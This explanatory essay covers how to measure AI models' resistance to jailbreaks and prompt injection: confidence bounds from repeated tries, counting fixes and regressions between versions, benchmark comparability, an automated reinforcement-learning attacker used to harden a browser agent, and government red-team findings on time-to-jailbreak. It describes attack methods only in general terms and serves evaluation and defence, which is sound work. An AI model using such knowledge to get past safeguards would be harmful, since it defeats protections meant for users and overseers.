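Suppose a tester sends the school-play request for a doctor's note to a new model 300 times, and the model refuses every time. If the attack really succeeds with probability p on each try, the chance of seeing no success in n independent tries is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For small p, it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 tries, the bound is about 1%.

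A 1% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. His chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634, or about 63%.

A tester who stopped after 100 tries would have a 37% chance of missing the same attack.

The calculation assumes that the tries are independent. If another model writes 300 very similar versions of the request, nearly all of them may succeed or fail together, so they may provide much less information than 300 independent tries would.

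How the tester divides the tries among attacks also matters. If he sends 300 different stored attacks once each and none works, the bound of about 1% applies to the average success rate across the collection. One of those attacks could work half the time and have failed on its only try. Without the number of attempts per attack, readers can't use OpenAI's statement about regressions to calculate a bound on either the average success rate or the rate for a single attack.

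OpenAI does account for repeated attempts in a test of prompt injection by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its 2026 arenas and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario. This chance averaged 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In OpenAI's automated tests of prompt injections hidden in outside material, Astra resisted 99.79% of queries on average. If each query independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 queries. Real attacks differ in strength, so the best ones could succeed sooner.

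### Counting fixes and new failures

Suppose a developer has 500 stored attacks, of which 40 work on the old model and 30 on the new one. The attack success rate has fallen from 8% to 6%. The developer may have fixed ten weaknesses and introduced none, or fixed 30 and introduced 20.

| Result for each attack | Repairs only | Repairs and regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Works on both models | 30 | 10 |
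| Works only on the old model (fixed) | 10 | 30 |
| Works only on the new model (newly opened) | 0 | 20 |
| Works on neither model | 460 | 440 |
| **Total working on the new model** | **30** | **30** |

The developer should therefore report the number of changes, often called flips, from success to failure and from failure to success. The 20 new weaknesses are regressions in the strict sense, and the fall in the overall rate hides them.

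The number of flips also affects how strong the evidence of improvement is. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a split as one-sided as ten fixes and no new failures, in either direction, would occur about once in 500 times. A split at least as wide as 30 fixes to 20 new failures, again in either direction, would occur about one time in five, so it would be weak evidence that the new model was any better on these attacks.

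A single try on each model isn't enough to identify a real flip. An attack that works half the time on both models will give different results in half of single-try comparisons, even though nothing has changed. The developer should run each attack several times on both models, or at least rerun the ones that seem to have flipped. It can then publish the four counts without revealing any of the attacks.

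### Scores from different test sets

Flip counts require running the same attacks on both models. When the attacks change, even the overall rates may no longer be comparable. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) is an example. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, sends models harmful requests in plain form, then sends the same requests disguised with known jailbreaks. It calls the fall in the share of safe answers between the plain and disguised requests the resilience gap.

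In version 1.0, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without attacks to 18.65% with them, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Version 0.5 had reported a gap of 19.8 points for text models. Maple and colleagues warn against concluding from this difference that models had become much more resistant, because the models, requests, attacks and automated judges had all changed.

The choice of models had a large effect on the results. Version 1.0 covered eight open models, with an overall gap of 7.57 points. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the earlier figure, so the other five must have averaged roughly −0.5 points. The researchers had planned to test ten models, but two dropped out when the hosting service changed what it offered. If both had been small models with gaps of 21 points, the overall gap would have been about 10 points, without any model becoming less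 safe.

A negative gap means the model gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts than to plain requests. It might have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand them, or the judge might have misread its answers. The published results don't show which of these happened.

The judge's errors are another problem. On a calibration set of human-labelled answers, it marked 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and 37.9% of the safe answers as unsafe. The second rate can't hold across the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers as unsafe, and it flagged only 18.65%. Its error rate evidently depends on which answers it grades, so a new test set can change its accuracy even if the judge stays the same.

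A developer can improve its test without losing the comparison by running both the old and new test sets on both models for one release. OpenAI met the basic requirement for comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol by running the same prompts on both. It warns against comparing these scores with those in earlier system cards. It also says the scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, so they may not reflect the model users had at the time.

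### How the Atlas loop makes new tests

OpenAI's work on its browser agent, Atlas, shows how a developer can keep producing new attacks and use them to make patches. OpenAI trained an adaptive attacker model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success over many attempts. The attacker can read the simulated agent's full reasoning, which helps it identify why an injection failed.

OpenAI uses the successful attacks to train the next version of the agent, prioritizing those the current version fails to resist. If outsiders start using a new technique, the company can add it to the process. This resembles the rapid-response method, but OpenAI tries to find the attacks before criminals do and retrains the agent itself.

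According to OpenAI, the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. Some attacks led the agent through harmful tasks that took tens or hundreds of steps. Earlier automated attackers had mostly produced simpler failures, such as a single unwanted tool call. But OpenAI didn't give success rates for attacks before and after the retraining, so its account doesn't show how much safer Atlas became.

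OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve it, so it aims to make attacks increasingly difficult and expensive. If OpenAI is right that the problem will persist, developers will have to keep searching for new attacks after every patch.

### When a test becomes training data

When OpenAI replays an attack it has already trained an agent on, a refusal may show only that the agent learned that example. A refusal before the training was evidence of how the agent handled an injection it hadn't seen.

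Suppose a developer has 500 requests for a forged doctor's note and trains a model to refuse 400 of them. The model then refuses all 400 and 90 of the 100 it hasn't seen. Its refusal rate is 98% overall but only 90% on new requests.

The developer should still replay the 400, because a failure on any of them shows that the patch hasn't held. But it should report those results separately from results on unseen attacks. It should also separate results for the attacker that produced the training data from results for other attackers, because a model may learn to resist that attacker's habits. OpenAI's held-out attackers help with this problem.

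A test can become less reliable even if none of its prompts enter the training data. If a developer tries 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best score, that score is probably due in part to luck. A new set of attacks would give a fairer estimate.

MLCommons keeps its attack prompts private so that developers can't tune their models to them. Maple and colleagues point out that a model may learn to recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse it even when the request inside is harmless. The secrecy is only partial, because the 264 requests underlying the prompts come from a public practice set. MLCommons plans to replace these with private requests, and it lets authorised auditors examine the withheld material.

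OpenAI had a related problem when it measured Astra's hacking ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the material during training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. This also matters for the jailbreak replay, which used ExploitBench to measure success. If Astra already knew some of the answers, the benchmark would overstate how well it could exploit unfamiliar flaws, but the replay would still show that the old jailbreaks didn't get Astra to help with the benchmark's tasks.

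Tests also become less useful for measuring progress when nearly every model passes them. OpenAI has retired two older prompt-injection tests for this reason, though it could still rerun them to catch regressions.

### Attacks from outside the company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, independently tests companies' models and often measures how long its experts need to break them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to break two models released six months apart, but AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

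Davies (2025) gave an example with about the same ratio in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work. His team took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model and just over seven hours to find one for another model released six months later. Davies calls a jailbreak universal if it reliably gets harmful help throughout a task that requires many exchanges with the model.

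The ten-minute attack was already public. It presumably failed on the later model, since the team needed seven hours to break that one. If so, a developer that replayed only the public attack would have recorded a pass for a model that experts could break within a day.

Time is a rough measure, as Davies acknowledges. It depends on the attackers' skill and tools, and both improve. It also reflects the effort of discovering a jailbreak, which can be much greater than the effort of using one someone else has found. But time can show progress that a record of whether the team succeeded would not, since the institute's experts eventually broke every model.

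The effort needed to jailbreak a model also varied with the type of request. One model took around five hours to break on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful ones. Davies attributes such differences mainly to how much companies invest in particular safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be more resistant, or that a model that resists biological requests well will also resist requests for help with fraud.

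Automation may reduce the effort needed. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that it says produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

These results all predate Astra, so they don't show how long the institute would need to jailbreak it. Four private testing companies found no jailbreaks in Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria, even though OpenAI told them which stage of its safeguards had blocked each attempt. But OpenAI's own search found new jailbreaks, and OpenAI says some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. It hopes to make them take considerable time and effort to find.
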